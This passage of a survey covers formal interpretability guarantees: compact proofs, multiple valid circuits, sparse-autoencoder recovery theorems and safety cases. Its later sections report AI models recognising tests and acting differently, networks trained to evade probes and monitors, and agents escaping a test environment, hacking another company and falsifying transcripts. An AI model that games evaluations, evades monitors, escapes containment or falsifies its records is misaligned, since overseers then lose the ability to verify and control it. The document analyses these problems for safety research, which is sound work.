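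| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts separately, moving averages | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Bound parts separately, without moving averages | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |
| Crudest approximation of the path that bypasses attention | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 0.0003% |

The last three proofs are about equally long, yet one gives a fairly informative bound and another gives a vacuous one. A mistaken explanation can make the bound weak but never false, because the proof accounts for everything the explanation omits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations from any source, by how tight a bound they support and how short the proof is.

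The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors accumulate. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and a very simple matrix approximates this product well. But if the proof approximates each of the four matrices separately and combines the errors in the worst possible way, the error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound becomes trivial. Similarly, a hundred errors of +1 or −1 with random signs typically add up to about 10 in magnitude, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest that estimates for the typical case may have to replace worst-case proofs.

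Later work has extended the approach to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks trained on modular addition and covers the layers of ordinary neurons that the first study left out. It aims for proofs whose length grows only linearly with the number of weights. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of networks trained on the operations of mathematical groups gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

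The largest models in this line of work are language models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* runs its main experiments on one with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The paper also measures how features interact in a 124-million-parameter model of the same kind and in Pythia models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. It outlines how to build a proof automatically from features learned across all of a model's layers, whereas researchers had to write earlier proofs by hand. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error from the previous layer by a constant and adds a new error, which arises partly because features interact. The resulting bound is vacuous for the whole model and informative only within single layers of neurons. On average, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only 30% of the total feature contribution, so a proof that follows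 one feature per neuron leaves most of the computation unexplained.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect certificate would not show that a circuit is the only valid account of a behaviour. In the XOR network, 16 of the 64 possible sets of nodes compute x₂ correctly on every input. Five of these are subset-minimal, and a verifier would certify all five: {1}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {3,4} and {3,5}. The first reads x₂ directly, while the others compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ and combine them.

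Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same ambiguity in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on the test data, with an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. When they varied the width of the hidden layers, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but more than one remained.

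These networks are tiny, and larger ones are impossible to search exhaustively. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves under certain assumptions that a task can have circuits that share no parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways generated the answer in parallel.

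Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts the network's behaviour may be good enough. Whether it does depends on the claim. One certified circuit is enough to show that certain parts suffice for a behaviour, but not that the network relies on one mechanism rather than another, or that disabling those parts would reliably stop the behaviour. In the XOR network, setting node 1 to 0 makes the output always 0, but setting nodes 2 and 4 to 0 as well restores the original behaviour, because nodes 3 and 5 also form a working circuit.

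## Recovery guarantees for sparse feature dictionaries

Circuits are easier to understand if each part has a clear meaning, but single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these directions. It writes each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

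x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N, where most of the coefficients zᵢ are 0.

A one-layer encoder computes the coefficients from x. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce the reconstruction error while keeping few coefficients active. Some versions penalise the sum of the coefficients, while the common TopK version keeps only the k largest. Researchers call the directions "features" and hope that each represents a concept the network uses.

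Reconstruction error is easy to measure, but it does not show whether the features are the network's own concepts, and there is no list of a real model's true concepts to compare them with. Recovery theorems address this question indirectly by stating conditions under which a method must find the directions that generated the data.

### How many features can be active at once

The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute dot product between two of its directions, all scaled to length 1. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) gives a classical condition for a known dictionary. If

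k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then an activation with at most k active features has only one code that sparse, and standard algorithms find it. For μ = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, so at most five features can be active.

To see why, suppose two such codes gave the same activation. Their difference c would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and the directions weighted by c would add up to zero. Taking the dot product with the direction that has the largest entry cᵢ gives |cᵢ| ≤ (2k − 1) · μ · |cᵢ|. This is impossible when (2k − 1)μ < 1, which is the same condition. Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen (2014) showed in *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* that the limit on k approaches 1/μ if the coefficients differ greatly in size. For μ = 0.1, that allows up to nine active features.

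A large dictionary cannot have very low coherence. The Welch bound, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) discusses for language models, implies that 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.0325. The classical condition then allows at most 15 active features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello trained dictionaries of this size on the language model Pythia-160M with 40 active features, so no choice of directions could have met the condition.

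Recovery may still be possible when the classical condition fails, because that condition guarantees recovery even in the worst case. For suitably random directions, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that about 2k · ln(N/k) dimensions are enough. With k = 40 and N = 4,096, that is about 370 dimensions, well below 768. But trained dictionaries are not random, and Nelson and colleagues point out that they often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions because the coefficients cannot be negative. Such pairs push μ close to 1, where the classical condition allows at most one active feature.

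### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions

Perfect reconstruction is not enough to identify an unknown dictionary. Suppose the true features are (1,0) and (0,1), with non-negative coefficients. The directions (1,1), (1,−1) and (−1,1) also reconstruct every activation exactly, using at most two at a time. The true dictionary is sparser if its features usually occur alone, but the wrong one is sparser if they usually occur together with equal strength, because (1,1) alone can then reconstruct the activation.

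*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that an autoencoder can reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any true feature. Training can also get stuck at a worse solution, in which one dictionary entry responds to both features and another never responds. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) nevertheless relies on a theorem that every local optimum recovers the true directions if μ is below 1, the codes are sparse and the noise is bounded. This theorem is too strong, because an entry that never responds receives no gradient and can stay inactive.

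### What the recovery theorems assume

Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 give conditions that rule out such failures:

- Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that features occur independently, that no two directions have a positive dot product, that the dictionary has room for every feature, and that features are so rare that two almost never occur together. The best autoencoder then recovers them.
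- Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that each activation contains at most a fixed number of features, that the directions are nearly orthogonal, and that active coefficients are not too small on average. With n features in total, any two must occur together in far less than a fraction 1/√n of the activations that contain one of them. The features are then unique, apart from their order, their scale and the possible splitting of one feature into several.
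- A second theorem in the same paper adds random Gaussian directions, similar feature frequencies, a suitable bias and a very wide autoencoder. A simplified training algorithm then finds every feature.
- Nelson and colleagues assume that two autoencoders reconstruct every activation with an error of at most ε, that the features occur in varied combinations, and that adding up the features active in any two activations roughly preserves the length of the code. The two dictionaries and their codes then nearly agree, and the difference vanishes as ε goes to 0. This theorem is about agreement between training runs, which could also agree on the wrong features.

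The theorem of Cui and colleagues requires that no two features have a positive dot product. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can meet this condition, so a 768-dimensional activation could hold at most 1,536 features. The theorem also requires features to be rarely active, which conflicts with dictionaries that use 40 features at a time. When two opposite features are active together with strengths 1 and 0.8, for example, the activation contains only the difference of 0.2, and the autoencoder recovers one weak feature.

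The training theorem of Chen, Sheen and colleagues requires roughly n · (1/p)^(1/h²) dictionary entries, where n is the number of features, p is the fraction of activations to which each entry responds, and h measures a feature's strength. If p = 0.01 and each activation contains three equally strong features, the formula gives a million entries per feature. With 40 equally strong features, it gives 10⁸⁰. In their simulations, three entries per feature were enough, because when some entries learn a feature, others become less likely to learn it. The proof does not account for this effect.

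### The limits of a one-layer encoder

Even with the right dictionary, a standard autoencoder may compute the wrong coefficients. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no one-layer encoder can recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active at once.

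The proof compares the encoder's output for single features with its output for pairs. Before the ReLU, the encoder is linear, so adding feature j to feature i shifts i's coefficient by a fixed amount. The coefficient of i must be the same with and without j, so this amount must be 0. If this holds for every pair, the encoder keeps all N features fully separate, which is impossible because the activation has fewer than N dimensions.

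O'Neill and colleagues note that the theorem concerns exact recovery of all codes, so an encoder could still be approximately right on most inputs. But the loss of accuracy can be substantial. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) took trained dictionaries that nearly matched the known directions in artificial data and replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation. For one dictionary of 3,072 features, this raised the correlation between the inferred and true coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98.

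O'Neill and colleagues found that, on GPT-2, an encoder with a hidden layer lowered the reconstruction error from 0.061 to 0.055 and the average number of active features from 36 to 31. But 22% of its dictionary entries were never active, compared with 11% for the standard encoder.

### Recovery on artificial data

Researchers know the true directions in artificial data, so they can check whether training finds them. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. TopK autoencoders recovered 85% of them, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty recovered none. About ten features were active at a time, whereas the approximation behind Tang and colleagues' theorems requires an average of at most one.

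Choi and colleagues used random feature directions, with an average of 60 independently chosen features active at once. The average similarity between the directions TopK learned and the true ones fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. Their method, which optimises each code separately throughout training, recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried. The activations therefore contained the information needed to recover the features, but standard training failed to extract it.

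Higher coherence makes the task harder. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), standard autoencoders did well on independent directions, but over 95% of the dictionary stopped responding when the directions shared a large common component. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models. The paper also describes work on fine-tuning a model so that its activations become sparse combinations of nearly orthogonal directions. As with smoothing, the guarantee then applies to an altered model.

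### Concepts that contain other concepts

Low coherence doesn't help if features occur together too often. The theorem of Chen, Sheen and colleagues limits this co-occurrence to 1/√n, which is 0.8% for 16,384 features. But every activation that represents a Border collie also represents a dog, which is a co-occurrence of 100%.

Suppose the general feature, "dog", has unit direction p, and the specific one, "Border collie", has unit direction c, at right angles to p. A Border collie produces the activation p + c. The true dictionary reconstructs this with two coefficients of 1, which sum to 2. A dictionary containing the combined direction (p + c)/√2 reconstructs it with a single coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so a sparsity penalty favours the combined direction. The "dog" entry then responds to other dogs but not to Border collies.

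In a language model, a dictionary entry for words that start with S can fail to respond to "short" because the entry for "short" already includes the information that the word starts with S. This is called absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrated it with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the autoencoder merged the two.

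The sparsity penalty can also remove the specific concepts. *HiPACE* (2026) compares the loss from representing k active subconcepts separately with the loss from using only their shared direction. If α measures how much each subconcept differs from that direction, the shared direction gives a lower loss when the penalty exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With three active subconcepts and α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.375.

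Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes this for weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. If a concept needs two dimensions, a dictionary can cover them with many different sets of directions.

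### Different dictionaries from different seeds

When the true concepts are unknown, researchers can still check whether retraining produces the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, and two of about 33,000 for Pythia-160M shared 42%. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

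Stability across random seeds depends on the type of autoencoder. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its results were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute such findings to smaller dictionaries and to training with a sparsity penalty, which they also found more stable than training with TopK.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They compared features only by decoder direction and found that a feature had, on average, a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Features that reappeared in nearly every run carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for predicting the next word. Features that almost never reappeared often responded to punctuation or word fragments. As a group,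 these features covered similar regions of the activation space in every run, so the runs seem to divide the same region in different ways.

Two runs can also learn the same directions but differ in which ones are active. Nelson and colleagues measured the overlap in active features on Pythia-160M, defined as the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Deviation from preserving length | Overlap of active features |
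|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 |
| Allowing negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 |
| Also penalising the deviation | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 |
| Also using a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 |

The TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81, but only 40% of active features overlapped. The theorem predicts agreement when the error is small and the code's length is preserved, yet the version with the smallest error had the least overlap. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an error of 0.15 on activations of length 1 is far from 0. The measured deviation is also an average, while the theorem assumes a limit on the worst-case deviation.

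Choi and colleagues' method improved agreement between dictionaries by 17.6% and between coefficients by 35.9% over the average of six other methods, across vision and language models. In their artificial data, agreement between runs correlated strongly with recovery of the true features. Agreement is therefore useful evidence of recovery, but a method with a consistent bias, such as absorption, could produce the same wrong features in every run.

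### Usefulness without uniqueness

The reconstruction error may contain missing features. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error into a part that can be predicted linearly from the activation and a remainder that cannot, and suggests that the predictable part is mostly dense structure and features the dictionary has not yet learned. For Gemma-2-9b, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that general-purpose dictionaries left more linearly predictable error than dictionaries trained on clinical text.

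Paulo and Belrose defend sparse autoencoders as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. A user doesn't need to know whether the dictionary is unique to test whether a particular feature detects a concept or changes the model's behaviour. The four versions that Nelson and colleagues trained differed greatly in stability but had nearly the same accuracy, between 0.906 and 0.909, at identifying known concepts from a few features.

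Simple baselines also do well on such tasks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. With classifiers that used five features, these versions came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on dictionary features with ordinary classifiers across many datasets. The dictionary features sometimes did better on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage.

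Plausible descriptions are weak evidence too. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights still produced features that seemed interpretable.

A dictionary is least reliable as evidence that a model lacks a concept. Paulo and Belrose found many interpretable features that appeared in one training run but had no counterpart in another, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Someone who examined only the dictionary from the second run could have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent these concepts.

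## Which guarantees can support a safety case

An incomplete dictionary of features is most harmful when someone uses it to argue that a model is safe. In medicine and other fields where failures can kill, developers use a safety case to argue that a system is safe. They state a claim about the system, break it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence such as test results or a proof. They also state their assumptions, such as which patients a medical system will serve.

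### Where an explanation enters

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) sets out a reusable argument for one claim in a safety case, that people can understand a system well enough for its intended use. The developer has to show that the explanation method is right, that explanations reach the right people at the right time and place, and that those people can understand the format. To be right, the method must provide the kind of information the safety case needs and be faithful to the model.

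Theorems about explanations deal almost entirely with faithfulness. They don't help if a correct explanation reaches a doctor too late or doesn't address the doctor's question.

Ward and Habli apply their argument to a system that diagnoses eye disease with two networks. The first turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis. Ward and Habli call this structure faithful by definition, because it is how the system works. A clinician can catch mistakes in the map by comparing it with the scan. But the structure does not explain how the second network gets from the map to a diagnosis.

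Explanations can help people investigate an accident or prevent one. Investigators need a correct account of one known input, but preventing an accident requires a claim about inputs nobody has seen yet, which is much harder to guarantee.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, built part of a safety case for a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the risk of pneumonia grows. Explanations provided evidence at three points:

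- Training data: Jia and colleagues traced one wrong prediction to the training examples that influenced it most. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients who had needed the tube again, so they excluded such patients from training.
- Medical plausibility: they averaged attribution scores over the whole dataset. Sedation level and the share of oxygen in the inhaled air ranked highest, while ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero, as clinicians would expect.
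- Robustness: they searched for changes to one patient's data that would reverse the prediction. The changes they found involved at least five of the 25 features.

The scores near zero are weaker evidence than they look, because the baseline was the lowest value of each feature. If the data code one gender as 0 and the other as 1, every patient coded 0 gets a gender score of exactly 0, even if the network relies heavily on gender. Switching the code for each patient and running the network again would directly test whether it relies on gender.

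The robustness search shows that changing five features is enough to reverse the prediction. It cannot prove that smaller changes never do, which robustness requires. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is too few in any case. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety", and that clinical trials will often be necessary too.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

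In 2024, Clymer and colleagues sorted possible safety arguments for advanced AI into four kinds: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent one, the system could cause one but is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Explanations of a model's internals matter most for arguments about trustworthiness, because tests of what a system can do provide much of the evidence for the first two kinds.

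In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), Zhao proposes software that keeps a safety case up to date as developers change a system. Each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record of the property, measurement, result and conditions, with a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact model file. The fingerprint makes it harder to certify one network and deploy another. Zhao lists "the absence of deceptive circuits" as an example of a property, but a record format cannot establish that property, and neither can any current method.

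The rules for combining records need justification too. Zhao gives the example of two models that vote, with robustness values of 0.8 and 0.6, and suggests 0.6 as a conservative value for the pair. Suppose each value is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted attack. Both models may meet this standard on only 40% of inputs. On the other inputs, one model may be confidently wrong and decide the vote, so the guaranteed value for the pair is only 0.4.

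### Five tests for a guarantee

Five questions help to decide whether a guarantee can serve as evidence in a safety case:

1. Can the user check its premises on this particular model?
2. Is its bound strong enough to rule out something that matters?
3. Does it cover the inputs that the system meets in use?
4. Is it about the deployed network and a property connected with harm?
5. Does it survive inputs, or training, designed to defeat it?

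| Guarantee | Checkable premises | Strong bound | Inputs met in use | Right network and property | Survives pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | No: four runs can refute diminishing returns, but confirming them can take exponentially many | Rarely: a set with 63% of the best score may lead to a different prediction | Uncertain: the premises may fail on any new input | Partly: deployed network, but a high score on masked inputs has little to do with harm | No: a changed input or retraining can break the premises |
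| Completeness | Yes: the Shapley value needs none, and integrated gradients mainly needs an output without jumps | No: it fixes the total, not the individual scores | Yes: it holds for each input separately | Partly: deployed network, but the total does not measure harm | Partly: the total stays correct, but training can change the scores without changing realistic predictions |
| Shapley error bounds | Yes: the user's software draws the masks, and probabilities are bounded | Yes, at a cost: an error of 0.01 can take millions of runs | Yes: with new samples for each input | Partly: deployed network, but the value function may answer the wrong question | Partly: the error bound holds, but training can manipulate the exact scores |
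| Smoothing certificates | Yes: averaging over masks makes the premise true | Rarely: keeping a quarter of the parts limits the certificate to two additions | Yes: if the system computes a certificate for each new input | Only if the less accurate averaged network is the one in use | Yes: for any additions up to the certified number |
| Verified explanations | Yes: the verifier needs only the weights and a region, apart from rounding | Sometimes: the prediction cannot change, but the explanation may keep most pixels | Rarely: each proof covers only the surroundings of one input | Yes: if a changed prediction could cause harm | Yes: for every input in the region, though new weights need a new proof |
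| Certified circuits | Partly: for agreement with the network, but not for minimality | Rarely: the permitted error can multiply a class's odds by 7 or more | Rarely: each certificate covers inputs near a few examples | Partly: deployed network, but agreement is not safety | Partly: it holds within the region, but another circuit may take over if someone disables this one |
| Dictionary recovery | No: nobody knows the true features or how often they occur together | No: real reconstruction errors are too large for the theorems to ensure recovery | Uncertain: new inputs may contain features that were absent from the training data | Partly: the activations are the deployed network's, but features are not behaviour | No: retraining can change how the network represents a concept |

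Verified explanations meet most of these requirements, but each proof covers very few inputs. Compact proofs cover every input but have so far given useful bounds only for small networks.

Proofs have an advantage over monitors when developers train networks to pass the check. If a developer trains a network until a verifier accepts it, the network has the verified property, although perhaps for a useless reason. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer ignores every background. Training until a monitor stops raising alarms may instead teach the network to evade the monitor. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites work by Bailey and colleagues on probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's activations. Bailey and colleagues reduced the share of cases that a probe detected to zero, although this required access to the probe or control over training.

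### A claim that a verifier can support

Consider the claim "this vision classifier ignores the background within radius ε". For an image x with background pixels B, it means that the network predicts the same class for every image z with

zᵢ = xᵢ outside B, and |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε inside B.

The pixels outside the background are a sufficient explanation. Checking this takes one query instead of one per pixel, because the user has already chosen the set of pixels.

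The claim can hold at one point and fail at another. In the three-input example, suppose input 2 is the background, the network predicts "yes" when f is at least 1.5, and ε = 0.4. At (1,1,1), lowering input 2 to 0.6 leaves f at 2, so the answer stays "yes". At (0.6,1,1), f is 1.6, and the same change lowers it to 1.2, so the answer becomes "no".

A developer can combine proofs with sampling to support a broader conclusion. Suppose the developer draws 3,000 images at random from those the system receives in use, and the verifier proves the claim for every one. With 95% confidence, the claim then fails for at most about 0.1% of such images. If the verifier runs out of time on an image, the developer has to count that image as a possible failure.

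At 20 minutes per query, the average limit for VGG16 in the 2026 competition, this would take about 42 days on one machine. The queries are independent, so 100 machines could finish in ten hours.

The safety case still has to state its assumptions that someone has marked the background correctly, that future images come from the same source, and that rounding does not change the result. It also has to justify ε. A radius of 8/255 covers slight changes in shade, but not snow in place of grass. The developer can test that change by pasting in new backgrounds and running the network, but this gives evidence only about backgrounds like those tried.

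### A claim that none of these theorems states

The claim "This language model pursues no hidden goal" is much harder to support. A proof needs an exact statement, and nobody has defined, in terms of a network's weights, what it means to pursue a hidden goal. The theorems in the table concern other things, such as the division of a score or the effect of small changes to an input.

Combining these guarantees would not show that a network has no hidden goals. A certified circuit shows that certain parts of the network are enough to reproduce a behaviour near a few examples. Ruling out hidden goals would require showing that no part of the network produces a different behaviour on inputs far from those examples. Finding no suspicious feature in an incomplete dictionary doesn't show this either, because the dictionary could be missing the relevant feature.

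There are also far too many possible inputs to search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt contains one particular sequence of 20 tokens. A random 20-token sequence matches with a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁴, so random testing would never find the trigger.

Developers can prove narrower claims about language models. If a prompt has ten places with four permitted wordings each, there are about a million versions. Running the model on all of them shows whether it ever begins its answer with a forbidden command, provided the software always picks the most likely token. This is a complete proof for those prompts, but it doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does or show how it would respond to other prompts.

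Explanations are better suited to refuting the claim that a model has no hidden goal than to supporting it. Finding a component that detects when nobody is watching and then changes the model's actions would be strong evidence of a hidden goal. Failing to find such a component is much weaker evidence that the goal doesn't exist.

### What clean tests can show

Without a proof, developers rely largely on testing. If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes 3,000 independent tests with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.1%, this is 5%. So 3,000 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%.

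A failure rate of 0.1% may not be low enough. At that rate, a system that handles ten million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million takes about 30 million tests without a failure.

The limit also applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. A language model that recognises a test may behave differently in use, and then even millions of tests without a failure would not bound how often it fails there.

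Henry describes how Anthropic investigated this problem in its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took no misaligned action (one that conflicts with its developer's intentions) in 100 scenarios designed to elicit one. If the scenarios count as independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3%. But in over 80% of the scenarios, the model's output described the situation as a possible test.

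Researchers then looked for directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent this suspicion and altered the activations to suppress it. With some directions, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 8% or 9%, although most settings gave between 0% and 5%. Random directions had no such effect. The 3% limit therefore did not hold for a version of the model that was less suspicious of being tested.

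The result does not give the failure rate in real use, because the researchers tested an altered network and the alterations may have affected more than its suspicion that it was being tested. The explanation is also disputed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

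### What developers report in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of the structure of a safety case, though its conclusions are graded judgements rather than theorems. One of its numbered claims is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". The supporting arguments draw on experience with earlier models, adversarially designed training, the training process itself, and an assessment of the models' alignment. One listed limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

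Incidents can change such judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic also uses interpretability to measure how often its models recognise tests. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one. In 43% of the transcripts, the score indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

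These figures show that the audit has a problem, but not how serious it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If an audit had 3,000 clean transcripts and 43% of them provided no evidence about normal behaviour, the remaining 1,710 would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.18% instead of 0.1%. Even that bound assumes that the judge identified the affected transcripts correctly and that the others represent normal use.

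Investigators do not always have access to a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Henry, investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Activations could have provided separate evidence, but METR could not query the main model involved, and the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in its 91-page report.

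Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic is investing in methods that read activations. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how networks work. It now prioritises research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring and investigations of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey reports that current tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

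### Proofs or imperfect tools

The argument for proofs is strongest when a failure would be catastrophic or someone may be trying to cause one. A proof covers every input in its region, including those no tester would think of, and it holds even if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, doubts that interpretability can provide such assurance for advanced AI. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he doubts that researchers will ever understand enough to give "robust guarantees".

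His team instead favours imperfect tools that researchers can test on tasks with a clear outcome. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team regrets spending much of 2024 judging sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity. It learned more from direct tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on dictionary features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but most of the evidence contradicted this.

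Critics think this approach gives up too much. One commenter on the essay argues that demanding results within ten years discourages fundamental discoveries, whose uses are almost impossible to predict. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that tools that translate activations into words can invent the thoughts they are supposed to detect. It also predicts that success on a metric will replace understanding as the goal.

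Good controls can reduce the risk of such mistakes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to pictures of people, according to a standard analysis of brain scans. Several interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing explanations against explicit alternatives and reporting the uncertainty. The random directions in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment were a control of this kind.

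Even an unreliable tool can improve safety if it catches failures that other tools miss. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's text misses 10% of dangerous actions, and one that reads its activations misses 50%. If their errors are independent, only 5% of dangerous actions get past both, but if the activation monitor misses everything that the text monitor misses, the combined miss rate remains 10%.

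Independence must therefore be checked, like diminishing returns in the greedy theorem. A developer can stage dangerous actions, collect those that the text monitor misses, and count how many of those the activation monitor catches. The result may not hold for a model that learns to evade both monitors.
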